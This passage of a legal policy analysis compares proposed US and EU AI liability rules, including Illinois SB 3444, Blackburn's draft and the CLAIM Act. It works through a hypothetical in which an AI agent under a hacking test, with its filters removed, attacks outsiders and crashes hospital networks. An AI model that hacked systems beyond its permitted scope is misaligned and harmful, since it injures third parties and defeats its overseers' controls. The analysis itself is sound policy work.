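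At a hearing the day before, Hawley gave an example similar to the hospital case. He argued that the makers of a recklessly designed agent should be responsible if it were to "crash a hospital ER", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. In a test of hacking ability, the developer would have trouble denying that it had reason to know the agent might hack. The dispute would be about the safeguards. The developer would say that the institute asked it to remove the filters and promised to isolate the model instead, and a court would have to decide whether relying on that promise was reasonable.

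The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. The Act already counts revenue lost through an interruption of service as a loss, which would help the hospital group. But it bars civil claims for negligent design of software. Unless the senators changed that sentence, developers would cite it in their defence.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Those third parties would include outsiders harmed by a test. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

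The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written model bills for legislators. It proposes reserving strict liability for catastrophes, so liability would become stricter as the harm grew, which is nearly the reverse of the Illinois bill. A single $400 million outage might fall below the threshold for a catastrophe, and the hospital group would then still have to prove carelessness.

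Bills pending in Congress lapse when the current term ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and plan bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Those bills will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* that the law does not settle which company is liable when agents from three companies cause harm together. A test of several models at once could raise the same problem.

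| Measure | What it would do | Harm during a test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bar claims for mass harm without intent or recklessness | Probably covered if the developer has a federal testing agreement | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Protect developers when professionals use AI for clients | Not covered | Introduced June 2025, no further action listed |
| Ball's proposal | Protect certified developers from claims over misuse | Probably not covered | Policy paper |
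| California SB 813 | Make audits relevant evidence | Covered | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 57(12) | Waive fines but keep liability | Covered in official sandboxes | Law |
| Senate duty of care | Require precautions against catastrophe | Unclear | No text by mid-September 2026 |
| Blackburn's draft | Create strict liability and compulsory evaluations | Covered if the model counts as a product | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
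| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers and operators liable for hacking | Probably covered | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue | Probably covered | Draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bills | Create strict liability for catastrophes | Depends on the size of the harm | Model text |

### What companies, officials and critics want

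OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that the country should avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and that state laws can help if they bring the states into line with a federal system. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, PPC Land reported.

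OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent rules is reasonable and supports a single standard, but it doesn't justify a shield. Congress could also end the inconsistency by making every developer strictly liable.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later asked the federal government for something narrower, a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked towards voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Since these conversations would be between competitors, the waiver would probably be from antitrust law and would not affect a hospital's claim for damages.

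Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated such requests from AI companies as a single demand for a liability exemption. He told a House committee in September 2026 that Congress should refuse it, because the best guarantee of safety is that creators are "liable for what they build and generate". His view is compatible with Trump's opposition to new AI rules, since existing tort law already makes careless companies pay. But it does not go as far as the bills above, because without an exemption the hospital group would still face the same doubts about duty, financial loss and evidence.

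Safety groups also opposed the Illinois shield. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said there was no reason to reduce AI companies' liability, and cited a poll in which 90 per cent of Illinois residents opposed exempting the companies. His organisation commissioned the poll, and few people would say yes if asked whether to exempt companies from liability. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, made the stronger argument that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about these risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance as a first step, because it would push insurers to estimate the risks realistically.

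Critics oppose wider liability for different reasons. According to the RISE Act's findings, legal uncertainty slows the responsible use of AI, and Trump says that new restrictions would hold back American technology. At a panel described by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, experts warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. That warning is fair when applied to the Hawley–Murphy bill, which Murphy promoted by saying that heads of big AI companies could face prison. It is a weaker objection to civil liability, which does not depend on intent.

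Companies are also limiting their liability by contract. One large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Like a developer's agreement with a testing body, such terms do not bind third parties.

### Two rules for the same outage

Suppose the hospital group is in Illinois, Illinois law governs its claim, and a jury again finds the developer 25 per cent at fault. Illinois generally makes a defendant with at least that share of the fault liable for the whole loss. A careless developer would therefore owe $400 million if the court accepts the network damage as property damage.

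Under Senate Bill 3444, the hospital group could sue as it can now. The loss is below $1 billion, so it would count as a critical harm only if at least 100 patients died or were seriously injured.

Suppose the agent disables three such hospital groups, causing $1.2 billion in total losses. If the developer has a federal testing agreement and was careless but not reckless, the bill would bar all three groups' claims against it. The institute may be immune, and the contractor has only $20 million. The three groups would then share that $20 million, less than 2% of their losses. If the agent had disabled only one group, that group could have recovered its full loss.

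Under Blackburn's draft, by contrast, the developer would owe the full loss in both cases, even with reasonable care, if a court accepted that the model was a product and that its tendency to attack outsiders was a defect.

| Rule | Careless developer, $400 million outage | Careless developer, $1.2 billion outage | Careful developer, either outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law today | $400 million | $1.2 billion | Nothing, unless a court applies strict liability |
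| With Senate Bill 3444 | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing for the $1.2 billion outage |
| With Blackburn's draft | $400 million | $1.2 billion | The full loss |

The two rules also give the developer different financial incentives to study its model before the test. If the $2 million study cuts the chance of the larger outage from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, it saves the developer $9.6 million in expected damages under Blackburn's draft, but nothing under the Illinois bill unless a court would consider it reckless to skip the study.

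Blackburn's draft is harsh on a developer that did the study, though. The developer would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day if it refused the test, and if it agreed, it would have to pay for mistakes by the government's testers. That strengthens the case for an indemnity covering the institute's share of the loss.
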